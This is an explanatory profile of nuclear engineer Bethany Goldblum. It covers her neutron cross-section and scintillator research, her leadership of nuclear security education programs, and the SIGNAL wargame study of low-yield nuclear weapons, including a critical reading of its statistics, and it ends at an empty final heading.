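# Bethany Goldblum: from nuclear physics to wargaming at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

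## Who is Bethany Goldblum, and what does her nuclear research measure?

Bethany L. Goldblum is a nuclear engineer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) and the University of California, Berkeley. Her experiments measure how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron or splits, and how much light neutrons produce in the materials that detect them. She is also executive director of the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium, a federally funded group of universities and national laboratories that trains nuclear security specialists.

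People who do not follow nuclear physics are more likely to come across Goldblum in debates about nuclear crises and military AI. IGCC's *Bethany Goldblum*, a profile from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, lists AI for nuclear security among her research areas, and a biography at CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists experimental wargaming. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which human players' decisions shape what happens. Goldblum was already working in physics when she joined Andrew Reddie on the Project on Nuclear Gaming, which built a wargame to serve as an experiment. Reddie is a Berkeley public policy researcher who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, according to IGCC's *Andrew Reddie*.

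### Training and posts

Goldblum did her graduate work at Berkeley between 2003 and 2007. *Bethany Lyles Goldblum*, her entry in Academic Tree's mentorship database, lists Stanley Prussin and Lee Bernstein as her advisers. After her doctorate in 2007, she held a Clare Boothe Luce Chancellor's Postdoctoral Fellowship at Berkeley, joined the nuclear engineering department at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in 2010, and returned to Berkeley in 2012. Those dates come from the Krell Institute's *UC Berkeley Nuclear Scientist to Receive Corones Award*, which announced the prize she won in 2020 for leadership, community building and communication. Berkeley Lab's *Community Building Award for NSD's Goldblum* (2020) linked the prize to her work with nonproliferation organizations and her mentoring of young scholars.

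Biographies of Goldblum list different current titles. Berkeley Lab's *Who Are We?* lists her as a staff scientist in the laboratory's Nuclear Science Division and an associate research engineer in the university's Department of Nuclear Engineering. IGCC lists the same two posts, and its text cannot be much out of date because it mentions a role she held until 2024. *Bethany Goldblum*, a contributor page at the national security law site Lawfare, lists her as an associate professor and a member of the Faculty Advisory Board at Reddie's lab. A recent appointment could explain the difference, but Berkeley Lab's description is safer to use.

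She also leads the Bay Area Neutron Group, which applies neutron physics to nuclear security. The team includes university faculty, students and scientists from the Department of Energy's laboratories. Thibault Laplace and Juan Manfredi, who co-authored much of her detector work, were her postdocs.

### The surrogate method

Her early research concerned cross sections, which measure how likely a nucleus is to undergo a given reaction when a particle strikes it. Reactor designers need them for every isotope that matters in their fuel. The direct way to measure a cross section is to put a sample in a neutron beam and count the reactions, but this works badly if the sample decays quickly. Thorium-231, for example, has a half-life of 25.5 hours, so a target made of it would lose about 86% of its atoms over a three-day run.

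The surrogate method can get around this because such reactions happen in two stages. A neutron merges with a nucleus to form an excited "compound" nucleus, which then decays, for instance by splitting (fission) or giving off gamma rays. Physicists can often make the same compound nucleus by firing a light ion at a different, more stable target. They measure how often it decays in the way that interests them and apply that probability to the neutron reaction.

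Goldblum's doctoral thesis applied the method to the fission of uranium-236 by neutrons, to probe the effects of angular momentum. A neutron that strikes uranium-236 makes excited uranium-237. Experimenters can also make uranium-237 by firing helium-3 at uranium-238. If the helium-3 picks up a neutron, it leaves as an alpha particle, and uranium-237 remains. The alpha particle's energy shows how much energy stayed in the nucleus. Because uranium-236 has a half-life of millions of years, experimenters can also measure its fission directly and check whether the indirect method gives the right answer. Goldblum's papers from this period are easy to miss because she signed them B. F. Lyles.

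The thesis covered both versions of the method. The absolute version calculates the cross section by multiplying the probability that the compound nucleus forms, taken from a theoretical model, by the probability that it decays in the chosen way, taken from the experiment. The decay probability is the number of decays of that kind divided by the total number of compound nuclei formed. That total is a source of error because any impurity in the target adds false events to it.

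In the ratio version, the experimenter runs the same ion reaction on two similar targets, one of which leads to a neutron reaction with a well-known cross section. Goldblum, Stroberg and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect Determination of the 230Th(n,f) and 231Th(n,f) Cross Sections*, wrote the relation at a given excitation energy as

σ₁ = κ × (ε₂N₁ / ε₁N₂) × σ₂

σ₁ is the unknown cross section and σ₂ the known one, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of fissions counted from each compound nucleus, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the efficiencies of detecting those fissions. The constant κ corrects for differences in target thickness, beam and running time. The formula no longer includes the total number of compound nuclei, which removes what is often the largest systematic error. In this experiment κ was 0.32, so if both targets had given equal fission counts at equal efficiency, the unknown cross section would have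 been 32% of the known one.

The 2009 experiment used a helium-3 beam from the 88-Inch Cyclotron at Berkeley Lab on thorium-232 and uranium-236 targets. It produced the first experimental value for the fission of thorium-231 by neutrons, and a new one for thorium-230, where earlier measurements had differed from the standard reference tables by up to 200%. Average uncertainty was about 10% in the energy range that matters for fast reactors. The choice of thorium was also relevant to security, because thorium fuel breeds its fissile material inside the reactor, which removes the need for enrichment plants that could also make weapons-grade uranium.

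This method relies on the Weisskopf–Ewing approximation, which assumes that the odds of each kind of decay depend on the compound nucleus's energy and not on its spin (angular momentum) or parity (a symmetry property of its quantum state). A passing helium-3 nucleus generally gives the target a different spin than an incoming neutron does. This matters little at high energy, where the nucleus can decay into so many states that the differences average out, but at low energy a few states dominate, and spin can determine which of them the nucleus can reach. Between 1 and 6 MeV (million electronvolts), the shape of the thorium-230 results followed the direct measurements well. Below 1 MeV the results departed significantly from those measurements, and Goldblum and colleagues suggested that the approximation may fail there.

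### Where the method breaks down

Neutron capture is a harder test than fission because, when the approximation fails, the probability of capture is particularly sensitive to angular momentum. In capture, the nucleus keeps the neutron and sheds the extra energy as gamma rays. Goldblum, Prussin and colleagues (2010) applied the ratio version to capture in *Surrogate ratio methodology for the indirect determination of neutron capture cross sections*. They identified captures by "statistical tagging", counting all the gamma rays in a chosen energy band. This yields plenty of data but does not distinguish one isotope's gamma rays from another's, and Goldblum's next capture paper identified possible contamination of the target as the largest non-statistical uncertainty in earlier ratio work of this kind.

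*Indirect determination of neutron capture cross sections on spherical and near-spherical nuclei* (Goldblum, Wiedeking and colleagues, 2012) is the most informative paper about the method's limits, largely because its results were poor. The team bombarded molybdenum-92 and molybdenum-94 with deuterons (a proton and a neutron bound together) for seven days. When a deuteron gives up its neutron to the target and the proton flies on, the target becomes the same nucleus that neutron capture would have made. The team tagged the captures in two ways, statistically and by looking for a specific gamma ray that unambiguously identifies the isotope.

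The absolute version missed the reference values for molybdenum-92 by up to a factor of four. The ratio version was closer, but its results were still mostly too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2 with the single gamma ray as the tag, and too high by a factor of 2 to 3 with the statistical tag. The two tags therefore gave results from the same experiment that differed by a factor of at least three over most of the range.

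The method may not explain all of the disagreement with the reference values. The experiment covered 80 to 890 keV, but above 125 keV (0.125 MeV) the reference values come from calculation alone. The detector also sat at different distances from the two targets, which the team estimated could have made the angular momentum distributions differ by up to a factor of three. But the method also failed a check that needs no reference data. Below a certain energy, the excited molybdenum-93 nucleus cannot emit a neutron, so it must decay by gamma rays, and the measured probability of that decay should be 1. Both tags gave values far below 1, so both missed a large share of the decays.

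The team attributed much of the difficulty to the shape of the nuclei. Molybdenum-92 has a closed shell of neutrons and is nearly spherical, and spherical nuclei have fewer low-energy states to average over than deformed ones. To support this explanation, the team compared the two tags across a range of energies. A constant ratio between them would mean that both carried the same information. The ratio ranged from 1.40 to 2.14 in molybdenum-93 and from 0.33 to 0.53 in molybdenum-95, which is further from the closed shell. Goldblum and colleagues called the molybdenum-95 ratio roughly constant, but it varied slightly more in proportion than the molybdenum-93 ratio (about 60% against 53%), so the comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation than it appears. The ratio method gives fission cross sections good to around 10% above about 1 MeV, but it does not yet give usable capture cross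 sections for nuclei like these.

### How much light a neutron makes

The same cyclotron serves her group's other main line of work, on scintillators. A scintillator is a material that gives off light when radiation deposits energy in it. Organic scintillators, which are rich in hydrogen, are widely used to detect neutrons: the neutron carries no charge and makes no light itself, but it knocks a hydrogen nucleus, a single proton, loose inside the material, and the proton makes the light. To turn a flash back into an energy one has to know how much light a proton of each energy produces. Brown, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Proton Light Yield in Organic Scintillators using a Double Time-of-Flight Technique*, set out a way to measure the whole curve at once. (The journal version dates from 2018.) It works like this:

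1. The cyclotron fires pulses of deuterons into a block of tantalum. Some of them break apart and send out neutrons with a wide spread of energies.
2. A neutron flies about 7.3 meters to the scintillator under test. The time from pulse to flash gives its speed, and so its energy E. A 10 MeV neutron needs about 170 nanoseconds.
3. Inside the scintillator the neutron bounces off a proton and leaves at an angle θ to its original path. The recoiling proton produces the flash.
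4. One of five detectors off to the side catches the neutron. Its position fixes θ, and the proton's recoil energy is then E sin²θ. For a 10 MeV neutron that scatters by 30°, sin²θ is one quarter, so the proton carries off 2.5 MeV.
5. A second flight time, from the scintillator to the side detector, gives the energy the neutron has left, which in this case should be 7.5 MeV.

The second timing makes the method robust. It gives the proton's energy in two more ways, by subtraction (10 − 7.5 = 2.5) and from the remaining energy and the angle (7.5 × tan²30° = 2.5). If the three values disagree, the neutron probably hit a carbon nucleus or collided twice, and the analysis can discard the event. The second timing also identifies which pulse a neutron came from. Pulses leave the cyclotron every 111 nanoseconds, but flights last from 80 to 400, so slow neutrons from one pulse arrive mixed with fast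 ones from the next.

Brown and colleagues used about 14 hours of beam time to measure curves for two commercial liquids, for protons from 1 to 20 MeV. Most earlier work of this type used neutrons of a single energy, so each detector position gave only one point on the curve. Other methods use the brightest flashes that neutrons of a known energy can produce, but the maximum brightness is hard to locate exactly, and in practice the result depends on simulation. Researchers have since applied the new technique to other materials. *Comparative scintillation performance of EJ-309, EJ-276, and a novel organic glass*, a 2020 paper, used it on an organic glass for protons from 50 keV to 20 MeV.

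Security work needs neutron detectors because neutrons are a key signature of fissile material, as *A Neutron Sensitive Detector Using 3D-Printed Scintillators* (2025) explains. Calibration matters most for instruments designed to locate the source of the neutrons. A neutron scatter camera records two successive collisions of the same neutron. It uses the brightness of the first flash to estimate how much energy the neutron gave to a proton, and the flight time to the second collision to estimate how much energy the neutron had left. It then calculates the scattering angle from these two energies. If their true values are 2.5 and 7.5 MeV, the angle is 30°. A calibration that overstates the proton's energy by 20% would put the angle at about 32.3°, an error of some 40 centimeters for a source ten meters away.

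No theory yet predicts the calibration curve accurately. Light output does not rise in proportion to energy, because a slow or heavily charged particle deposits its energy so densely that some of it never becomes light, an effect called quenching. Laplace, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Simultaneous measurement of organic scintillator response to carbon and proton recoils*, extended the technique to carbon nuclei, for which data were scarce. They placed eleven detectors around the scintillator, including some positioned to catch neutrons that scattered backward. A neutron cannot bounce backward off a proton, because the two have nearly the same mass, so any neutron that scatters through 150° must have hit something heavier. A 10 MeV neutron scattered at that angle gives a carbon nucleus about 2.7 MeV.

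Goldblum and Laplace now maintain a public database of such measurements. According to the site's *About* page, Berkeley Lab added organic materials in 2023. The page also cites a 2025 paper on the database by Leila Shook, Laplace, Goldblum and others. Berkeley Lab counted more than 1,000 users from 47 countries in 2023. The group next aims to avoid some measurements by predicting an organic scintillator's properties from its molecular structure. UC Berkeley's *Postdoctoral Employee* (2025), a notice for a job in the group, describes this project, which uses cyclotron experiments to test the predictions.

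## How did nuclear security education lead her to wargaming?

When Goldblum took up wargaming, in about 2017, she had spent five years running programs that train nuclear security specialists. She had also trained in one as a graduate student in nuclear engineering. IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp 2016* (2016) lists a National Science Foundation fellowship in public policy and nuclear threats that she held from 2004 to 2006. After returning to Berkeley in January 2012, she founded a student research group, took over the boot camp she had once attended, and rose to lead the Nuclear Science and Security Consortium (NSSC).

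### The consortium

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation, funds the NSSC. It announced the first grant in June 2011, when Goldblum was still at Tennessee and many specialists in the field were retiring. The NNSA's *SUCCESS PIPELINE to Pair Leading Universities with National Laboratories* named Jasmina Vujic, a Berkeley professor of nuclear engineering, as director, and Michael Nacht, a Berkeley professor of public policy, as head of the policy work. The money was mainly for financial aid to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and some undergraduates, according to Government Executive's *Agency awards grant for developing nuclear security expertise* (2011).

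The NNSA has since renewed the grant three times. Each round has been worth $25 million over five years, or $100 million in all.

| Grant | Academic members | National laboratories | Goldblum's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7 | 4 | None at the founding |
| 2016 | 7 | 5 | Director of education, later executive director |
| February 2021 | 11 | 5 | Executive director |
| December 2025 | 9 | 6 | Director |

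Only Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, have belonged to the consortium throughout. In the latest round, MIT and the University of Washington joined, four universities left, and Pacific Northwest became the sixth laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA renews university consortium grant for research and development into nuclear science* (2021) lists the third-round members, and its 2025 announcement of the same title lists the fourth-round members.

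The Krell Institute called Goldblum "instrumental" in the 2016 renewal but did not describe what she did. She was the consortium's director of education that summer and its executive director by 2020. IGCC's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp* (2026) lists her as director of the newly awarded consortium, after two rounds as executive director. It also lists her as an associate professor at Berkeley and a faculty scientist at Berkeley Lab, so the professorship on her Lawfare page appears to be current and the research engineer title older.

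The consortium's main method is to require two supervisors for every NSSC fellow, an academic adviser at the university and a mentor at a national laboratory (Vujic and Goldblum, 2021, *Educating the Next Generation of Nuclear Experts*). The mentor brings the fellow into the laboratory's projects, often with a period of research on site. Athena Gallardo of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, for example, analyzed coral from Bikini Atoll with a mentor at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and had moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory by 2021. Fellows must also attend one summer program at a laboratory and one boot camp on policy, and can present their work to laboratory scientists at an annual workshop.

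Goldblum does physics research within this program as a member of its groups on nuclear physics, nuclear data and radiation detection. The publications that she and Vujic highlighted include one by Laplace on the light output of plastic scintillators.

Hiring is a fair measure of the consortium's success, since the NNSA wants recruits. Matt Napoli, who heads its nonproliferation office, said of the 2025 grant that the agency was "building a pipeline of potential future NNSA employees." Vujic and Goldblum counted 551 people whom the consortium supported in its first ten years. They completed 311 degrees, including 114 doctorates. About 43% of alumni were then working at national laboratories or elsewhere in government.

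That percentage is the best evidence of outcomes, but it cannot cover all 551 people. Only 131 alumni had ever held such jobs, so the 43% must refer to about 300 people at most. The rest presumably included students still in training and faculty. There is also no comparison group, and some of the students would have gone to the laboratories anyway, because the consortium recruits those who already show an interest in the field. The NNSA's 2021 figures of nearly 500 degrees and more than 140 laboratory hires combine three university consortia, so they do not show the results of this one. In a survey after the 2020 summer program at Los Alamos, all respondents said they would recommend it, but only two of that year's 14 participants came from the NSSC.

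### The boot camp

The Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp is older than the consortium. IGCC has run it since 2003, at first only for University of California students, and opened it to outsiders and laboratory staff in 2007. Goldblum attended in 2004, according to *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Enters Its Third Decade* (Ryan, 2024).

Sources disagree about when she began directing the program. The Krell Institute gives 2013, while her IGCC profile gives 2014 to 2024. Ryan's history supports the later start because it puts the political scientist Neil Narang in charge in 2012 and 2013. Narang is now director again.

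From 2014 to 2016, her work at the boot camp and at the consortium largely served the same students. By Vujic and Goldblum's figures, 53 of the boot camp's 79 participants in those years were NSSC students. From 2017 to 2019, only one NSSC student came each year, probably because George Washington University, which joined the consortium in its second round, started its own policy boot camp. In 2018 and 2019, 31 NSSC students went there.

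The July 2026 boot camp took 32 of nearly 150 applicants, about half with technical training and half from policy and the social sciences, according to IGCC (2026). They included graduate students, military personnel and an unusually large group from Los Alamos. Linton Brooks, a former head of the NNSA, has designed the curriculum since 2008.

Participants spend most of their time in lectures of about 90 minutes. IGCC's published 2026 timetable begins with how nuclear devices work and what they do, then covers deterrence, inspections of civilian nuclear programs, the policies of individual nuclear states, the law of armed conflict, and command and control. Goldblum taught the session on reactors, proliferation and the fuel cycle, and Reddie taught the one on AI and strategic stability. On the last afternoon, participants split into groups, worked through a crisis scenario and presented their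 solutions.

The boot camp mainly trains people, though some graduates go on to do research. In 2024 IGCC planned a pilot program to place graduates in eight-to-ten-week internships at NNSA sites. IGCC also describes an eight-week program whose interns write a paper suitable for publication.

Evidence of the boot camp's effect on careers is mostly anecdotal. IGCC counts more than 550 alumni, including Livermore director Kim Budil, but prominent examples don't establish a hiring rate. The most direct testimony comes from Matthew Kroenig, a Georgetown scholar who attended in 2003, a decade before Goldblum ran the program. He told Ryan there was a "pretty good chance" he would not be working on nuclear issues without it.

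Its funding has also become less secure. The NNSA and the Stanton Foundation supported the 2024 session. In 2026, a freeze on NNSA money already awarded left IGCC dependent on Longview Philanthropy, a private funder. IGCC is now trying to get the federal support back.

### The working group and the Corones Award

Goldblum started the Nuclear Policy Working Group in 2012. *Building a Foundation for the Future of Nuclear Security*, a Federation of American Scientists article by Erika Suzuki, Goldblum and Vujic, gives a practical reason. Berkeley's social science departments are mostly on the southwest side of campus and the physical sciences on the northeast, so undergraduates from the two rarely met. The group brought together students of nuclear engineering, physics, computer science, political science and public policy. They met weekly to discuss joint research and took turns presenting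 a topic. More senior researchers mentored the students and steered them toward laboratory internships.

The group set out to write policy recommendations and technical working papers, starting with nuclear forensics, which traces nuclear material to its origin. In April 2013 it held a public panel on the subject, with Nacht and Goldblum's former adviser Stanley Prussin among the speakers. It trained fifteen members in its first year. Suzuki, Goldblum and Vujic presented the group as a cheap alternative to a new degree program, but acknowledged that busy students drifted away because membership was informal. The NSSC funded the group through IGCC, so all three programs were connected from early on.

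This work was much of the reason Goldblum won the 2020 Corones Award, named after the founder of the Krell Institute. The selection committee, drawn from the national laboratories, academia and Krell, cited her achievements in nuclear physics, her mentoring and her part in creating nonproliferation organizations. It also praised her for teaching engineers, physicists and political scientists "a common language around nuclear threats", according to the Krell Institute. The committee's mention of creating organizations best fits the working group, since the consortium and the boot camp both existed before she joined them. Her postdoc Manfredi, who nominated her, wrote that she balanced guidance with letting young scientists make their own decisions about their research.

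### A call at the airport

Goldblum described her start in wargaming on *The Game's Afoot*, the first episode of The Risk Calculus, a podcast that Reddie hosts. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, had invited research proposals. A colleague at a national laboratory phoned Goldblum just before she boarded a flight and asked whether she wanted to take part in a wargaming project. She knew little about the subject but said yes, and ended up as the project director at Berkeley.

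In September 2017, Carnegie Corporation of New York announced a $500,000 grant to Berkeley, in partnership with Sandia National Laboratories and Livermore (*Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*). It was the largest of eight grants chosen from 50 proposals. The team was to use games to study how nuclear weapons with low yields or specially designed effects might change the risk of escalation. This work became the Project on Nuclear Gaming, and the main game it built was SIGNAL.

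*Experimental Gaming* (Reddie, 2019) describes how the partners divided the work over the two years of funding. Berkeley contributed its Goldman School of Public Policy and the NSSC. Sandia contributed experience in systems analysis and in games built for research. Livermore's Center for Global Security Research hosted workshops and provided expertise on weapons effects and international security. Both laboratories took student interns, including Reddie at Livermore. He also lists two other Berkeley researchers, Jake Tibbetts and Vamshi Balanaga, on a laboratory's team as well as the university's.

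Nacht was the principal investigator, with Sheryl Hingorani at Sandia and Wes Spain at Livermore as co-investigators. Vu (2019), in *Bringing out the science of wargames*, credited Nacht with helping to arrange the collaboration with the laboratories, which fits Goldblum's story of the phone call. At Berkeley, the project drew on nuclear engineering, political science, public policy, and electrical engineering and computer sciences. Students did much of the programming under a Sandia mentor and had a prototype in four months.

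The project relied on people and institutions that Goldblum already knew through her work in nuclear security education. Sandia and Livermore had been partners in the NSSC since 2011, and Nacht had led the consortium's policy work from the start. According to CSIS, Reddie was an NSSC fellow and deputy director of the Nuclear Policy Working Group while he worked on the project. Carnegie had favored proposals that combined technical and policy expertise and included people early in their careers, and the working group had been training such people for five years. But Carnegie paid for the game, while the NNSA funded the consortium.

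The evidence does not establish that Goldblum's education work caused her move into wargaming. She said she "kind of fell into" the field, and she did not name the colleague who called. Her physics had also given her contacts at the laboratories, so the invitation could have come through her neutron research. She did not mention the boot camp's closing simulation as an influence, though it may look like a rehearsal for wargaming. The consortium's role is clearer after the grant, when Reddie listed it as one of Berkeley's two contributions.

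Goldblum's influence on Reddie is better documented. He introduced her on the podcast as the person "to blame for my own foray into wargaming." According to his Livermore biography, his dissertation was about how to design and verify arms control agreements, so the game did take him in a new direction. Defense One's *Andrew W. Reddie* lists him as the working group's deputy director while he was still a doctoral candidate. It does not date the appointment, so he may have joined the group before or after the gaming project began.

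### The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

Reddie later founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab (BRSL), which studies the dangers of new military technologies. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, provided $1.86 million to launch it. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* cited the Project on Nuclear Gaming as part of the track record of the scholars involved. It named Reddie as the lab's leader and listed three faculty directors: former homeland security secretary Janet Napolitano, legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle and Nacht.

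Goldblum was not among them. Her documented role at the lab is a seat on its Faculty Advisory Board, listed on her Lawfare page. That page is undated, and her July 2026 IGCC biography mentions the consortium, the neutron group and the working group but not the lab. She may still hold the seat, but neither page describes what she does on the board or indicates that she helps run the lab.

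## What did the SIGNAL wargame test, and what did it find?

SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, tested whether tailored nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. These weapons have low yields or special effects, such as a strong electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Strategists have argued over them since the 1950s, and the debate revived in 2018, when the US government announced plans for a new low-yield warhead.

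Supporters of smaller nuclear weapons argue that an opponent may not believe a threat to answer a small attack with an enormously destructive weapon. They say a smaller weapon makes the threat credible and so helps to deter the attack. Critics reply that a weapon that kills fewer civilians weakens the moral taboo against nuclear use. They also worry that an opponent who sees a missile coming cannot tell whether its warhead is small or large, and may assume it is large. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) presented SIGNAL as a way to bring evidence to this dispute, which the scholars Vipin Narang and Austin Long had argued using theory alone.

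History provides little evidence, because only the United States has used nuclear weapons in war, in 1945, when no other country had them. In a 2018 article in Science, *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed generating the missing data with digital games that many people could play many times. In an experimental wargame, researchers run games under control and treatment conditions that differ in one variable, which in SIGNAL was the arsenal. If play differs consistently between the conditions, that variable is the likely cause.

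### A round of SIGNAL

Three players lead the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagonal tiles. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but starts with slightly more resources and a bonus point. The designers avoided familiar borders and the color red because early testers had associated the game with real countries. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recalled in *Wargames as Data* that players treated a large country at the top of one map as "Russia" and the region to its west as "Europe", though neither had a label.

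Small neutral states hold resources that all three players want, so players can clash without threatening each other's survival. These states cover about 17% of the map but drew 39% of the tokens that players placed, according to Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*. The game lasts five rounds, and each round has three phases:

1. **Signaling.** All players move at once. They put up to twelve tokens on tiles where they might act, and lay up to eight action cards face down. The back of a card shows only whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building. Laying a card costs money, so a threat has a price, but players can bluff because they need not use any card or token. They can also trade, make alliances and threaten each other by chat.
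2. **Action.** Players take turns, and chance decides who starts. On each turn a player either passes or matches one card with one token and pays to carry out the action. Conventional attacks can fail. The phase ends when everyone passes in the same rotation.
3. **Upkeep.** Players collect income, and anyone who cannot feed their population has to give up infrastructure. The game then updates the scores.

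Players earn points based on how much infrastructure they build, how many resources they control and how much of their home territory they keep, relative to the other two players. The three goals carry equal weight, so nobody can win by dominating one and neglecting the rest. A high-yield nuclear weapon permanently destroys six tiles, and a low-yield one destroys a single tile. An electromagnetic pulse weapon disables the infrastructure on a tile for one round. Each weapon has a rough non-nuclear equivalent, so players do not have to use nuclear weapons to pursue their goals.

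The rules do not penalize nuclear use, and a nuclear strike costs about as much as other military action. Letchford and colleagues wanted players to develop their own norms, because a built-in penalty would have influenced the behavior they were trying to measure. Some players did negotiate no-first-use agreements and nuclear umbrellas.

This design largely leaves out the dangers that critics of tailored weapons emphasize. Destroying an abstract tile has little of the moral weight of killing civilians. Each strike also reveals its card and takes full effect before anyone can respond, so players never have to decide how to react to an incoming missile of unknown yield. They face that uncertainty only during signaling, when a face-down nuclear card could be any type.

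### The results

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) analyzes 425 online games. In the 209 control games, the two nuclear players, Green and Purple, had only high-yield nuclear weapons. In the 216 treatment games, both also had low-yield and electromagnetic pulse weapons. Green and Purple always had the same arsenal, so the study does not cover a crisis in which only one side has these additional weapons.

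The players included volunteers, participants from a Berkeley social science laboratory and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most recorded sessions used paid players, but about a third of players were unpaid members of the public. Reddie and Goldblum kept only games that lasted at least three rounds and in which all three players stayed to the end.

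They first used logistic regression to estimate how tailored weapons changed the odds that anyone in a game used a nuclear weapon. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The coefficient for tailored weapons was 0.021, with a standard error of 0.218. Raising e to the power of 0.021 gives an odds ratio of 1.02, or 2% higher odds. The model's constant, 0.981, gives odds of 2.67 to 1 in the control games, or a probability of about 73%. The probability with tailored weapons was also about 73%.

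The table shows the main results converted in the same way, using the published coefficients and standard errors. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If the 95% interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant.

| Outcome | High-yield weapons only | With tailored weapons | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game: any nuclear use | 152 of 209 (73%) | 158 of 216 (73%) | 1.02 (0.67–1.57) |
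| Game: nuclear use before the last round | 127 of 209 (61%) | 142 of 216 (66%) | 1.24 (0.83–1.84) |
| Game: high-yield use | 149 of 209 (71%) | 149 of 216 (69%) | 0.90 (0.59–1.36) |
| Survey: recommended any nuclear use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 67 of 104 (64%) | 3.73 (2.10–6.62) |
| Survey: recommended high-yield use | 34 of 104 (33%) | 21 of 104 (20%) | 0.52 (0.28–0.98) |

The first row is compatible with tailored weapons cutting the odds of nuclear use by a third or raising them by more than half. In Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war*, Goldblum gave the margin of error as plus or minus 20% and said "we really can't say much and need more data to reduce this error bar." Her 20% is about one standard error, so the 95% interval is roughly twice as wide.

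Players knew which round was the last, so they could use nuclear weapons in it without fear of retaliation. Reddie and Goldblum therefore repeated the analysis without that round, and the increase in odds grew from 2% to 24%, which is still not statistically significant. It grew because 25 control games and 16 treatment games had their only nuclear use in the last round, so leaving that round out lowered the control group's total more.

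Reddie and Goldblum also analyzed nuclear use player by player, but this adds no independent evidence. The coefficient and constant are identical to those of the game-level model, and the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is almost double. That would happen if both nuclear players in each game received the same score. They report almost no effect on which player used nuclear weapons first (a coefficient of 0.009), but this largely repeats the same result because each game with nuclear use has only one first user.

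The 73% figure is not an estimate of real-world risk, because players had no real country at stake, and Letchford and colleagues saw some ignore the game's goals and use nuclear weapons at random. Players also used nuclear weapons in so many of the control games that adding tailored weapons could not have increased nuclear use by much.

### Why the survey gave a different answer

Reddie and Goldblum compared the game with a survey experiment where respondents read randomly varied scenarios and said what they would advise their leader to do. In the scenarios, a rival planned a military base in a neighboring country, then an unidentified attacker launched a cyberattack, and finally the respondents faced a nuclear threat. The comparison covered 208 people. In one group, both sides had only high-yield nuclear weapons, and in the other, both also had tailored ones.

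The share of respondents recommending nuclear use rose from about 33% without tailored weapons to 64% with them. The coefficient is 1.136 in the article's text but 1.316 in its table, and only the table's figure fits the other numbers reported there. The text also describes respondents with tailored weapons as about three times as likely to choose nuclear use. Based on the table, their odds were 3.7 times as high and their probability was about twice as high.

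The game's interval ends at 1.57, or 1.84 without the last round, while the survey's begins at 2.10, so a shortage of games does not explain the gap between the two methods. The survey's design probably explains part of it. Respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, which alone would make them more likely to pick at least one. The effect also shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's top recommendation. About 9% ranked nuclear use first without tailored weapons and 15% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

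Reddie, Booth and colleagues gave other reasons to expect different answers. Survey respondents face almost no consequences, do not deal with an opponent's response, and tend to report their ideals instead of how they would behave. Goldblum told Popular Science that the mismatch should make researchers cautious, because either tool may have biases that influence what people do. Without real cases for comparison, nobody can say which method came closer to how leaders would act.

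The evidence that low-yield weapons replace high-yield ones is similarly uneven. The article's abstract reports support for substitution across both methods, but only the survey result is statistically significant, and its interval barely excludes 1. In the survey, 13 fewer people recommended high-yield weapons when tailored ones were available, but 33 more recommended some kind of nuclear use, so substitution was smaller than the overall increase.

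In the game, the odds of high-yield use fell by about 10%, well within the range of chance. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The only nuclear weapons in the control games were high-yield, so the totals for "any nuclear use" and "high-yield use" should match, but the coefficients imply 152 and 149 games. Using 149 instead of 152 would raise the main estimate from 2% to 10%, so the 2% should carry little weight.

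Goldblum and Reddie later wrote that they had found "some support" for both increased use and substitution. That is a fair summary of the survey, but their Sandia collaborators Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta (2023) described the game more accurately in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories*, reporting no statistically significant difference in nuclear use.

### How many games would be enough?

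Reddie and Goldblum believed the 425 games made up the largest wargaming dataset collected to that point, and a critique in War on the Rocks described small runs as the norm even among wargames meant for analysis. But 425 games were still too few to detect a modest effect.

Researchers often plan for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. At the usual 5% significance level, this requires a coefficient about 2.8 times its standard error. The 24% increase corresponds to a coefficient of 0.214, so the standard error would need to be about 0.076. In the experiment it was 0.202, about 2.6 times that size. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so the team would need about seven times as many games, or roughly 3,000. Detecting a 2% increase would take about 350,000 games.

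With 425 games, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if tailored weapons raised the share of nuclear games from 73% to about 83%. A smaller effect could still matter a great deal in a real crisis, so the result is not evidence that tailored weapons are harmless.

Reaching 3,000 games would be hard. Letchford and colleagues counted 447 usable online games by December 2019, when the first collection campaign ended, about seven months after the public launch. At that pace, 3,000 would take about four years. Each game needs three people online at once, and players complained about waiting. Team members took turns on "play duty", logging in when someone was looking for opponents, but the researchers had to exclude those games from the data.

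### Can ordinary players stand in for leaders?

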